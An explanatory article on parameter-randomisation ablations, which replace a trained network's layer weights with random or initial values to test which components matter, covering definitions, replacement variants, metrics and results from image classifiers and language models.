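# Parameter-randomisation ablations: replacing trained weights with random ones to test which parts of a neural network matter

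## What does it mean for a part of a trained network to matter?

In a parameter-randomisation ablation, the experimenter overwrites the weights in one part of a trained neural network with random numbers, leaves the other weights alone, and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. A classifier has lost something it depended on if its accuracy drops to the level of guessing, but not if its accuracy hardly changes. This result alone is not enough to establish whether the part "matters", because researchers use that word for several different properties, and the same part can have one of them and lack another.

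### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable constants, called weights. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a network small enough to describe completely. It classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The 784 pixel values go to 20 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel value by its own weight for that pixel and adds up the products. It then applies the ReLU function, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ten further units do the same with those 20 outputs, and a final row of ten converts the result into a probability for each digit. Each row of units is a layer. The weights leading into a layer form a matrix, so a layer is a matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linear function. This network has 15,980 weights, compared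 with billions in a large language model.

The outputs of the units are activations. They change with every image, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Training starts from random weights. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) uses $\theta_d^0$ for the initial weights of layer $d$, which are drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{P}_d$ that depends on the type of layer and on how many connections run into and out of it. An optimiser then works through the training examples in small batches. For each batch it computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The digit network of Meyes and colleagues classified 94.64% of 10,000 new images correctly after 100 passes through 60,000 training images. Experimenters often save copies of the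 weights during training, called checkpoints. Checkpoint 0 holds the random weights from before the first update.

In the digit network each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Most deep networks have an additional path, the residual connection, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced to solve a puzzle. Extra layers should never hurt, since they could simply copy their input. Yet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18 (28.54% against 27.94%), and it did worse on its own training data too. The remedy was to carry the input $x$ of a block past the block and add it to the block's output:

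$$y = F(x) + x$$

A block of this kind copies its input whenever $F$ outputs zero. With residual connections the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, rely on the same device. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the standard description. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, passes the vectors through a series of blocks, and converts the last vectors into predictions of the next token. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP block. The attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and what a head does is move information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP block ("multilayer perceptron") is a small network much like the digit classifier, which processes each token's vector separately.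 Writing $h_l$ for the vectors that enter block $l$, and Norm for a step that rescales them, the calculation is

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)).$$

Every head and every MLP block adds to $h$, and nothing overwrites it. This running sum is the residual stream, and a component near the end of the model can use what a component near the beginning added. A component here is any part of a network that an experimenter can alter separately, such as a weight matrix, a layer, an attention head or a whole residual block.

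### From brain lesions to importance scores

Ablating a component means disabling or replacing it and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. The method comes from brain research. In the nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains, and those without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts. The best-known human case is the patient H.M., who could hardly form new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* uses his case to illustrate how researchers infer what a region normally does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablations in neural networks as the counterpart of these lesion studies. In machine-learning papers, "ablation study" can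 also mean a comparison that justifies a design choice by showing that a new module improves performance. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this use from the neuroscientific one, which aims to learn how a trained network works inside.

In a network, unlike a brain, the experimenter can compare the damaged system with an exact copy of the intact one. That makes it possible to define importance as a difference between two networks. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_D$ be the trained weights of the $D$ components, $\tilde\theta_d$ the replacement for component $d$, and $L$ the average loss on a fixed set of examples. The importance of component $d$ is then

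$$I_d = L(\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_d, \dots, \theta_D) - L(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d, \dots, \theta_D).$$

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives a more general definition that allows any performance metric and any way of disabling the component, with the rest of the model held fixed.

The score depends on the examples and the metric. When Meyes and colleagues disabled single units in the first hidden layer of their digit network, disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and disabling another lowered it by only 1.4. Disabling a third unit lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, but most of the loss was on the digit 1, so the unit would have scored far higher on a test set of ones. The score can even be negative for some examples. Disabling a fourth unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%.

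The choice of replacement also matters. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm: it can delete information about the input that later layers use, or it can "spoof" those layers by feeding them signals that belong to a different input or that never occurred together in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. To see how much of the usual damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant output that does the least harm in place of each component of GPT-2 small on a sentence-completion task. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did, so most of the damage measured by zero ablation in that model comes from the zero itself.

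An ablation score also needs a baseline, because removing any large set of components lowers a network's accuracy somewhat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compare each ablation with a control that ablates the same number and kind of components, chosen at random. They selected the attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed responsible for each of six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, ablating the selected set did more damage than ablating the random set. But ablating the set selected for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under another. A component can therefore score highly on addition problems because the model needs it for nearly everything. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the more general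 point that an ablation establishes the effect of that particular intervention on the prompts tested, but does not show that the behaviour resides in the ablated part.

### Four questions behind one word

Suppose that the metric, the examples and the control are all beyond reproach. "Does this component matter?" can still mean any of the following.

1. *Are its learned values needed, given everything else in the network?* To find out, keep the component, replace its weights with values that owe nothing to training, and leave the rest as it is.
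2. *Is the component needed at all?* Take it out of the trained network and see whether the remainder still works. Pruning, the permanent removal of parts to make a network smaller, depends on the answer.
3. *Is it enough by itself?* Disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives.
4. *Could training do without it?* Train a network that never had it.

Different meanings of "matter" can give different answers even for a layer that passes its input on almost unchanged. Savarese, Mazza and Figueiredo (2016), in *Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates*, describe a layer that copies its input exactly. It is a ReLU layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix, placed after another ReLU layer. Its inputs are never negative, so it outputs exactly what it receives. Suppose such a layer is two units wide and its weights are slightly off, with rows (1.01, 0.02) and (−0.01,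 0.99), and that the next layer chooses class A if the first number it receives is larger and class B if the second is. When the earlier layers produce (3, 1), the copying layer outputs (3.05, 0.96), and the network correctly answers A. When they produce (1, 3), it outputs (1.07, 2.96), and the network correctly answers B.

Suppose an experimenter replaces the layer's weights with random ones, say (−0.6, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.3). The input (3, 1) becomes (0, 3.6) and the network wrongly answers B, while (1, 3) becomes (2.1, 2.0) and it wrongly answers A, so the network needs the learned values. (A luckier draw could have preserved the order with only two units, but this is unlikely with hundreds.) Yet if the experimenter removes the layer and connects its neighbours directly, the last layer receives (3, 1) and (1, 3) and gets both right, so the network does not need the layer. The layer is not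 sufficient either, since earlier layers turn the image into (3, 1). A network trained without the layer can reach almost the same loss, because the other layers' weights already form a solution. The existence of a solution does not guarantee that an optimiser will find it, as the experiments of He and colleagues showed, but in those experiments the difficulty arose with the deeper plain network.

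One of the answers becomes less certain if the same layer has a residual connection. Savarese and colleagues point out that a residual layer copies its input when its weights are zero. With the random weights from before, the layer adds (0, 3.6) to its input (3, 1), which gives (3, 4.6) and a wrong answer. With random weights a tenth as large, it gives (3, 1.36) and the right answer. The trained layer did the same job in both networks, but whether its learned values are needed depends on the wiring around it and on the size of the random numbers.

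### The same splits in real networks

In image classifiers, how much a layer matters can depend heavily on how the layers are connected. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, found that deleting any single layer from a trained VGG network, which has no residual connections, reduced accuracy to chance. They could delete almost any one block from a 110-layer residual network with no noticeable effect. The deleted VGG layer lay on the only path from input to output, so the next layer received activations of a kind it had never received in training. In the residual network, a residual connection still carried the deleted block's input to the next block.

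Layers that nearly copy their input also occur in language models. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. Under simplifying assumptions about the weights, the later layers of a very deep transformer approach the identity. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the residual stream, relative to what is already there. This relative contribution drops sharply around the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. Skipping a single late layer had little effect on the calculations of the layers after it, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. A small change to the residual stream can therefore determine the prediction, and the toy example is too simple to show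 this.

Damaging a component can also do more harm than removing it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, disabled every unit and every connection, one at a time, in a very small network that played Space Invaders. Removing one particular unit along with all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score. Removing only the unit's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, because it left the unit in a state that the rest of the network could not compensate for.

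A component can be enough to produce a behaviour without being needed for it, because another component may carry the same information that a later layer requires. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, neither property bounds the other. Whether a component is enough by itself also depends on how strictly one takes "by itself". *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, set every component to zero except a chosen few and checked whether the behaviour remained. Activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another, is a more lenient test. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying one neuron's output restores a behaviour that also needs an attention head and the token embeddings, because the copied value already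 includes their contributions.

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether training could do without a component. They trained 152-layer residual networks both in full and with only the first residual block in each stage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, leaving out the other blocks raised the error only from 8.54% to 9.23%. On ImageNet it raised the error from 31.74% to 41.50%, so how well training can do without these blocks depends on the difficulty of the task. Further training can also compensate for components disabled after a network has been trained. When Meyes and colleagues disabled up to 80% of the filters (the units of an image-processing layer) in one layer of a larger classifier, further training soon restored most of the accuracy.

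A randomisation test directly measures only whether the network needs a component's learned values. The component still transforms its input, using either its own weights from checkpoint 0 (re-initialisation) or a fresh random draw (re-randomisation). All other weights keep the values they learned alongside the replaced ones, and the network gets no further training to adapt to the change. The test would therefore give the copying layer in the plain network a high importance score, even though the network would work just as well without that layer.

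## How is a randomisation test carried out?

The experimenter chooses a component and a source of random values, overwrites the component's weights with those values, and evaluates the network without further changes. If the values come from a random draw, the experimenter repeats the test with several draws.

### The two standard replacements

Zhang and colleagues define the two usual versions. They save a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training data), so a network trained for $T$ epochs ends with the weights $(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_D^T)$. Re-initialisation returns layer $d$ to its values at checkpoint 0:

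$$(\theta_1^T, \dots, \theta_{d-1}^T, \theta_d^0, \theta_{d+1}^T, \dots, \theta_D^T)$$

Re-randomisation puts a fresh draw from the initial distribution, $\tilde\theta_d \sim \mathcal{P}_d$, in the place of $\theta_d^0$.

A layer is robust if the network's performance hardly falls, and critical otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set no numerical threshold, because in their networks the two groups were far apart. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) used a threshold of 10% of the original accuracy for part of its analysis.

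The distribution $\mathcal{P}_d$ is usually simple. In the digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues, every weight of a layer with $n$ inputs starts at a random value between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. This range is ±0.036 for the first layer, which receives 784 pixel values, and ±0.044 for a layer with 512 inputs. Both replacements come from this distribution, and neither contains anything learned from data. However, $\theta_d^0$ is the draw from which the layer's training started, while $\tilde\theta_d$ is drawn independently of the rest of the network. The two can give very different results.

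Zhang and colleagues also reset layers to later checkpoints, replacing $\theta_d^T$ with $\theta_d^t$, which is no longer random because it includes $t$ epochs of training. This shows how early in training a layer reached values that can replace its final ones without much damage. A later checkpoint can do more damage than an earlier one. In some of their 50-layer residual networks, resetting many of the layers to checkpoint 1 did more damage than resetting them to checkpoint 0. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applies the same procedure to agents that learn by trial and error, measuring task performance instead of classification error.

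Re-initialisation requires checkpoint 0, the weights from before training, which most released models don't include. Mason-Williams and colleagues could therefore re-randomise but not re-initialise the layers of two public image classifiers and of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large. They could run both tests on Pythia-1B because its developers published checkpoint 0. Re-randomisation requires only the initial distribution, but even this can differ between models of identical design. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, tested fifty versions of the same 50-layer residual network and drew each model's random weights from the distribution used to initialise that model.

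### Which weights to replace

In residual networks, Zhang and colleagues replace a whole block at a time. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) reset each convolution (a layer that applies small filters across an image) inside a block separately, as do Gavrikov and colleagues. In Pythia-1B, Mason-Williams and colleagues treat four kinds of matrix as separate components, two in the attention layer and two in the MLP block. If a whole block is random, it adds a random function of its input to that input. If only one matrix is random, the block's other trained weights still process its output and may amplify or suppress it. We therefore can't infer the scores of a block's matrices from the block's score, or the reverse.

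Many layers also have biases, constants that the layer adds after the matrix multiplication. Mason-Williams and colleagues redraw the biases along with the weights. If an experimenter redraws only the matrix, the layer keeps its learned biases, so the test applies only to the matrix.

In some transformers, the output layer uses the same matrix as the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, so overwriting one also overwrites the other. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), a study of sequential choice, avoids this by giving the output layer a separate matrix before resetting that layer.

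Normalisation layers are the most awkward case. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, shifts and rescales each channel of a layer's output to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, but a finished network uses stored values, which reflect the outputs of the trained weights. Suppose the stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is 4, but the randomised layer's outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. After normalisation they have mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.125, an eighth of the intended standard deviation. This mismatch in scale causes some of the measured damage, which would occur even if the network didn't need the layer's learned values.

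Experimenters handle batch normalisation in different ways. Gavrikov and colleagues leave it as it is, because resetting it can disrupt the passage of signals through the network. Resetting it would also randomise little, since the learned scale and shift usually start at exactly 1 and 0. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) study how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. They recompute the mean and standard deviation after each random draw, which would restore the signal in the example above to full strength. Zhang and colleagues trained their main networks without batch normalisation, which made them considerably less accurate. Their 50-layer network misclassified 34.8% of ImageNet images without it and 28.2% with it. When they repeated the test on networks with batch normalisation, the contrast between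 robust and critical layers remained.

Transformers normally use a kind of normalisation that recalculates its statistics for every token, so it has no stored statistics that could go out of date, but it still has learned scales. In *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026) alter only the attention and MLP matrices, leaving these scales, the embeddings and the output layer unchanged.

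### Other kinds of random values

Both standard replacements discard everything the layer learned, even the overall size of its weights. Other variants keep one property of the trained weights and randomise the rest, or randomise the weights only partly. The table shows each variant applied to four trained weights, (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.6).

| Replacement | Example result | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
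| Re-initialisation | (0.2, 0.3, −0.1, −0.4) | the layer's own starting values | everything training changed in the layer |
| Re-randomisation | (−0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3) | the initial distribution | the learned values and the starting values |
| Norm-matched draw | (−0.77, 0.38, 0.19, −0.57) | the overall size of the trained weights | their individual values and signs |
| Shuffling | (0.3, 0.8, −0.6, −0.1) | the exact set of trained values | which connection has which value |
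| Sign-keeping draw | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3) | which weights are positive and which negative | their magnitudes |
| Rank-keeping draw | (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | the order from lowest to highest | the values themselves |
| Halfway to the start | (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, −0.5) | half of each change made by training | the other half |
| Added noise | (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, −0.5) | the trained values, approximately | differences smaller than the noise |

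The norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. For $n$ weights with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, that sum is $n(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$, so a large random matrix drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights has almost exactly the same norm. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to randomise whole Pythia models, with the embeddings randomised in one version and left trained in another.

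Any weight matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions (the singular vectors) and $\Sigma$ contains the amounts by which the matrix stretches its input along them (the singular values). Spiridonov and colleagues combine the trained singular values with random directions, or the trained directions with the singular values of a random matrix. The first combination keeps the trained matrix's norm exactly, because the squared norm is the sum of the squared singular values.

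The effect of shuffling depends on how far the weights can move. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, shuffled the weights of a 20-layer residual network across the whole network, within each layer, or within each filter. Only the last two keep each layer's own set of values. They trained the network after shuffling, so their accuracy results come from a different kind of experiment, but their measurements of how much each shuffle changes the weights apply here too. The standard deviation of the changes was 0.144 for shuffling across the network, 0.143 within layers and 0.092 within filters. It fell to 0.049 when they exchanged only weights of the same sign within a filter. A shuffle that preserves more structure may therefore do less damage simply because it changes the weights less.

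Frankle and colleagues also tested signs by combining the signs from one point in training with magnitudes from another point or from a new random draw. To test the rank order of the weights, Aizpurua and colleagues first reduced each matrix of a language model to a few distinct values, 32 in the matrix they examined most closely. They then drew 32 new values from a normal distribution with the original mean and variance. Replacing the old values with the new ones from smallest to largest preserves the order of the weights, while assigning the new values at random destroys it.

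Graded variants show how much randomisation a component can tolerate. Chatterji and colleagues move a component along the straight line between its initial and trained weights,

$$\theta_d^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_d^0 + \alpha\,\theta_d^T,$$

so that $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged and $\alpha = 0$ is full re-initialisation. At each point they also add normally distributed noise $u$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their criticality score is the smallest value of

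$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_d^T - \theta_d^0\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit, with $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ both between 0 and 1. The score is low if the component can return most of the way to its starting values and withstand a lot of noise there. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) applies this approach to the parts of a transformer. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) follows a second route back as well, through the checkpoints saved during training.

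Tests that add noise to the weights differ in how they set its size. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* uses multiples of each layer's standard deviation at initialisation, and *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses half the standard deviation of the layer's trained weights. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) adds noise of the same absolute size whatever the scale of the weights. The choice matters when comparing layers, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is mild for weights with a spread of 0.1 but overwhelms weights with a spread of 0.01.

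Papers on pruning use some of the same terms for a different experiment. In Singh and Liu (2021), *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, "reinit" means giving a pruned network new starting weights before training, and "layerwise shuffling" means randomly changing which connections are removed. The network is then trained in full, so its immunity to these changes is not evidence about whether a trained network needs its learned values.

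### Repeating the test

One random draw can be unusually harmful or harmless. Gavrikov and colleagues found standard errors of up to 45% for a few layers in some models, so they averaged their results over three draws. Mason-Williams and colleagues used ten draws per layer for their larger models.

Re-initialisation cannot be repeated in this way, because each trained network has only one checkpoint 0. To find out whether a result depends on the starting values, the experimenter has to train more networks. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 of their digit classifiers for this purpose, which would be far too expensive with a large language model. Even with repetition, the experimenter still needs a matched control, which is a comparison with randomly chosen components.

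### Measuring the change

Zhang and colleagues measure the share of test images that the altered network misclassifies. This error rate is easy to interpret, but it depends only on whether the class with the highest probability is the right one. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the probabilities $p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$ before randomisation and $q = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$ after it. The first class still has the highest probability, so accuracy does not change, although the network has become much less certain.

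The loss does change. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. If the first class is right, the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.92. If the second class is right, the loss falls from 1.61 to 1.05, even though the network still gives the same wrong answer.

Gavrikov and colleagues compare the two sets of probabilities directly. They treat them as vectors and calculate the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them:

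$$1 - \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert} = 1 - \frac{0.375}{0.735 \times 0.587} \approx 0.13$$

They measure a layer's criticality by averaging the cosine distance over all test images. This measure requires no labels, and it detects when a network switches from one wrong answer to another. If $p$ became $(0.20, 0.70, 0.10)$ on an image of the third class, accuracy would again stay the same, but the cosine distance would be 0.46. However, the distance does not show whether the answers got worse.

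The choice of measure can change which of two layers appears more important. When Mason-Williams and colleagues re-initialised the second layer of their digit classifiers, accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points and the loss rose by 0.285. Re-initialising the fourth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points but raised the loss by 0.317. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, was also larger for the fourth layer (0.314 against 0.267).

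For language models, researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. GPT-2's loss of 3.399 on a collection of Wikipedia articles corresponds to a perplexity of 29.9. Because of the exponential, the same increase in loss adds more perplexity to a weak model than to a strong one, so ratios of perplexity are easier to compare across models than differences. Cosine distances are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on the number of classes. If a classifier goes from complete certainty to equal probability for all $n$ classes, the distance is $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.42 with three classes and 0.97 with the thousand classes of ImageNet.

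## Which layers of image classifiers survive randomisation?

Zhang and colleagues found that resetting one layer of a small digit classifier to its starting weights (re-initialisation) did serious damage only if it was the first layer. The network, trained on MNIST, had three hidden layers of 256 units each and a final layer that produced the ten class scores. Giving any one layer fresh random weights instead (re-randomisation) reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The network could therefore still classify digits well without the trained weights of any one of its last three layers, but only if that layer's original starting weights replaced them.

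### Width and task difficulty

The upper layers of such a network become more robust as the layers get wider. Zhang and colleagues trained digit classifiers of several widths, five times each from different starting weights, and averaged the increase in error from re-initialising each layer except the first. This average was smaller for wider networks. Width also helped, though less, on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes as MNIST and a similar number of training images but is harder to classify.

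They attribute both results to spare capacity. A narrow network needs all its layers to solve the task. In a wide network, the first layer can learn most of what is needed, and the others can act as random projections, which mix their inputs in arbitrary proportions but preserve enough information for classification. On a harder task, more layers have to learn something specific.

Theoretical work that Zhang and colleagues cite shows that in extremely wide networks each weight moves very little during training, so re-initialisation changes the weights less. This could also contribute to the effect of width, and the width experiment alone cannot separate it from spare capacity.

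The effect of task difficulty also appears outside image classification. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* applied re-initialisation to agents that use camera images to steer simulated robot arms towards a target. All the agents had the same basic network. Their later layers could be reset with little damage to the values they had after a few epochs of training, and in nearly all the agents the recurrent layer, which carries information from one moment to the next, could be reset to checkpoint 0. Resetting layers to early or intermediate checkpoints did more damage in agents trained in scenes whose colours and textures changed at random, which suggests that these agents' layers kept learning for longer.

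### From VGG to residual networks

VGG networks stack many convolutions without residual connections. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found more critical layers than in the fully connected networks. As in the digit classifier, the critical layers were near the input, and the layers near the output survived re-initialisation.

Residual networks have critical layers at several depths. Between an initial convolution and a final linear classifier, these networks usually have four stages, each made up of several residual blocks. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the image representation and doubles its number of channels. The residual connection in the stage's first block therefore includes a convolution, which converts the block's input to the new shape so that it can be added to the output. Zhang and colleagues describe each stage as a small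 network, with critical layers near its beginning and robust ones after them.

The other blocks have a plain residual connection, and most of them tolerate re-initialisation. The table gives the test error of the intact networks and the average error after Zhang and colleagues re-initialised one of these blocks. The figure after ± is the standard deviation.

| Network | CIFAR-10, intact | CIFAR-10, one block reset | ImageNet, intact | ImageNet, one block reset |
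|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 8.40% | 9.77 ± 1.38% | 34.74% | 38.54 ± 5.36% |
| 101 layers | 8.53% | 8.87 ± 0.50% | 32.78% | 33.84 ± 2.10% |
| 152 layers | 8.54% | 8.74 ± 0.39% | 31.74% | 32.42 ± 1.55% |

The average damage from resetting one block is smaller in deeper networks. On ImageNet, accuracy falls by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the 50-layer network and 0.7 in the 152-layer one. The average damage is larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at every depth, in line with the effect of task difficulty in the fully connected networks. This difference is greatest in small networks. In the 18-layer network, many blocks that were robust on CIFAR-10 became critical on ImageNet. Damage also varies widely between blocks, as the standard deviation of 5.36 shows. Resetting all the robust blocks of a deep network together does far more damage than resetting one.

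Unlike the upper layers of the digit classifier, residual blocks that survive re-initialisation also survive re-randomisation. The residual network's final linear classifier, which has no residual connection around it, survives only re-initialisation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the input carried past a robust block is much larger than what the block adds to it, so replacing the learned addition with a small random one changes little. This fits the finding of Veit and colleagues that most blocks of a residual network can be deleted without much harm.

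Zhang and colleagues tried to use this robustness to defend a classifier against adversarial attacks, which slightly change an image's pixels to cause a wrong answer. They stored four random versions of every block in a small residual network. For each image, they picked one of two stages at random and replaced one of its blocks with a stored random version. Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images fell only from 91.05% to 89.45%. Under a weak attack, accuracy rose from 12.75% to 69.85%, because an attacker could no longer calculate exactly how the network would respond. Under a strong attack, it rose only from 0.33% to 6.71%, and an attack designed for randomised classifiers might reduce it further.

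Zhang and colleagues trained their main networks without batch normalisation or weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights), because both encourage changes in the weights or activations for reasons other than the task. Robust and critical layers remained clearly distinct in networks with either technique or both. With both, the 50-layer network's ImageNet error falls to 25.0%, so the distinction does not depend on poor training.

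According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also found robust and critical layers in transformers, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. An MLP-Mixer also uses patches but replaces attention with small fully connected networks that combine information across them. The datasets include LM1B, a large collection of English text, so the phenomenon is not limited to convolutional networks or images.

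### How far the weights moved

In the experiment on the digit classifier, robustness increased sharply after the first layer. This is evidence against one version of a simple explanation, that critical layers are the ones training changed most. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the first layer might change most because the gradients, which determine the size of each update, grow on their way back from the output to the input. If so, robustness should increase gradually from layer to layer.

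They also measured how much each layer's weights changed during training, using both the root-mean-square change over all its weights and the largest change in any single weight. Neither measure showed a clear relation to robustness in the digit classifier. In a 16-layer VGG network, the root-mean-square change was smaller in the robust upper layers, as the simple explanation predicts, but the largest single change was big in those same layers. In a 50-layer residual network, the weights of critical layers had changed slightly more on average, but this weak relation became unclear with batch normalisation and weight decay.

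Other properties of the weights also fail to distinguish critical convolutions from robust ones. In an 18-layer residual network, Chatterji and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds in the operator norm of each convolution's change, which is the largest factor by which the change can stretch any input. Their singular values also looked alike.

The distance a layer's weights move can't by itself predict how much accuracy the network loses. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight in one layer moves the weights by a distance equal to their own norm. This doubles the final scores for all classes, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. A much smaller change to the weights can reverse the order of two scores. The loss of accuracy depends on the direction of the change and on how later layers use the layer's output.

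A layer whose weights changed little during training will usually survive re-initialisation, because resetting them to their initial values hardly alters them. Zhang and colleagues report in the 2022 journal version of their paper that many robust layers changed this little. For such a layer, a small effect shows that training left it almost alone, but not whether the network would tolerate other values there.

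Distance from the initial weights may also help explain why resetting a layer to checkpoint 1 can do more harm than resetting it to checkpoint 0. In a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and weight decay, a few layers were further from their initial weights after one epoch than at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large early updates disrupt these layers and that later training gradually corrects them. But they found no clear relation of this kind on ImageNet.

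### From robust layers to generalisation

Zhang and colleagues connect their results to an old question in learning theory, which is why a network with millions of weights usually classifies new images well when it could simply memorise its training images. Classical bounds on the error for new data grow with the number of weights, $m$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the weights can return to their starting values, and this raises the training error by at most $\varepsilon$, only $(1-\rho)m$ weights contain anything learned from the data. The bound can then use $(1-\rho)m$ instead of $m$, provided it includes the extra error $\varepsilon$.

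The argument has several limits, most of which Zhang and colleagues point out. Bounds based on counting weights are usually so loose for deep networks that they allow any error rate. The new bound applies to the re-initialised network, not the original. The fraction $\rho$ can include only layers that survive being reset together. One also has to know which layers will be robust before seeing the training data. Zhang and colleagues considered this last condition easy to meet because the pattern was so regular that they could usually identify the robust layers from the architecture alone.

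Chatterji and colleagues replaced the division into robust and critical layers with a continuous measure. In their 18-layer residual network, most modules (their term for convolution or linear layers) survived re-initialisation, but some, such as the second convolution in the first block of stage 2, did not. The pattern was similar with another initialisation scheme and with another optimiser. When they gradually moved a single module from its trained weights back to its initial weights, the error rose steadily.

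Their measure, module criticality, is the lowest value of $\alpha^2\lVert\theta_d^T-\theta_d^0\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ at which the average training error stays within a chosen limit, 10% in the main comparisons. The fraction of the distance travelled in training that remains after the module's weights are moved back towards their initial values is $\alpha$, so the numerator is the squared distance between the initial weights and the point reached. The standard deviation of the noise added at that point is $\sigma$. Suppose two modules each travelled a distance of 10, so that distance alone would rate them equal. If one can be moved nine tenths of the way back ($\alpha = 0.1$) and withstand noise of $\sigma = 0.05$, it scores $1/0.0025 = 400$. If the other can be moved only one tenth of the way back ($\alpha = 0.9$) and withstand noise of $\sigma = 0.01$, it scores $81/0.0001 = 810{,}000$. A module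 that can be moved all the way back and still withstand a little noise scores zero, however far it travelled.

The ratio comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits the error on new data by comparing two probability distributions over the weights, one chosen before training and one after it. Here the first is centred on the initial weights and the second on the point to which the weights can return. If both have the same width $\sigma$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$, which is half the module's criticality. A smaller divergence means that the network needed less information from its training data.

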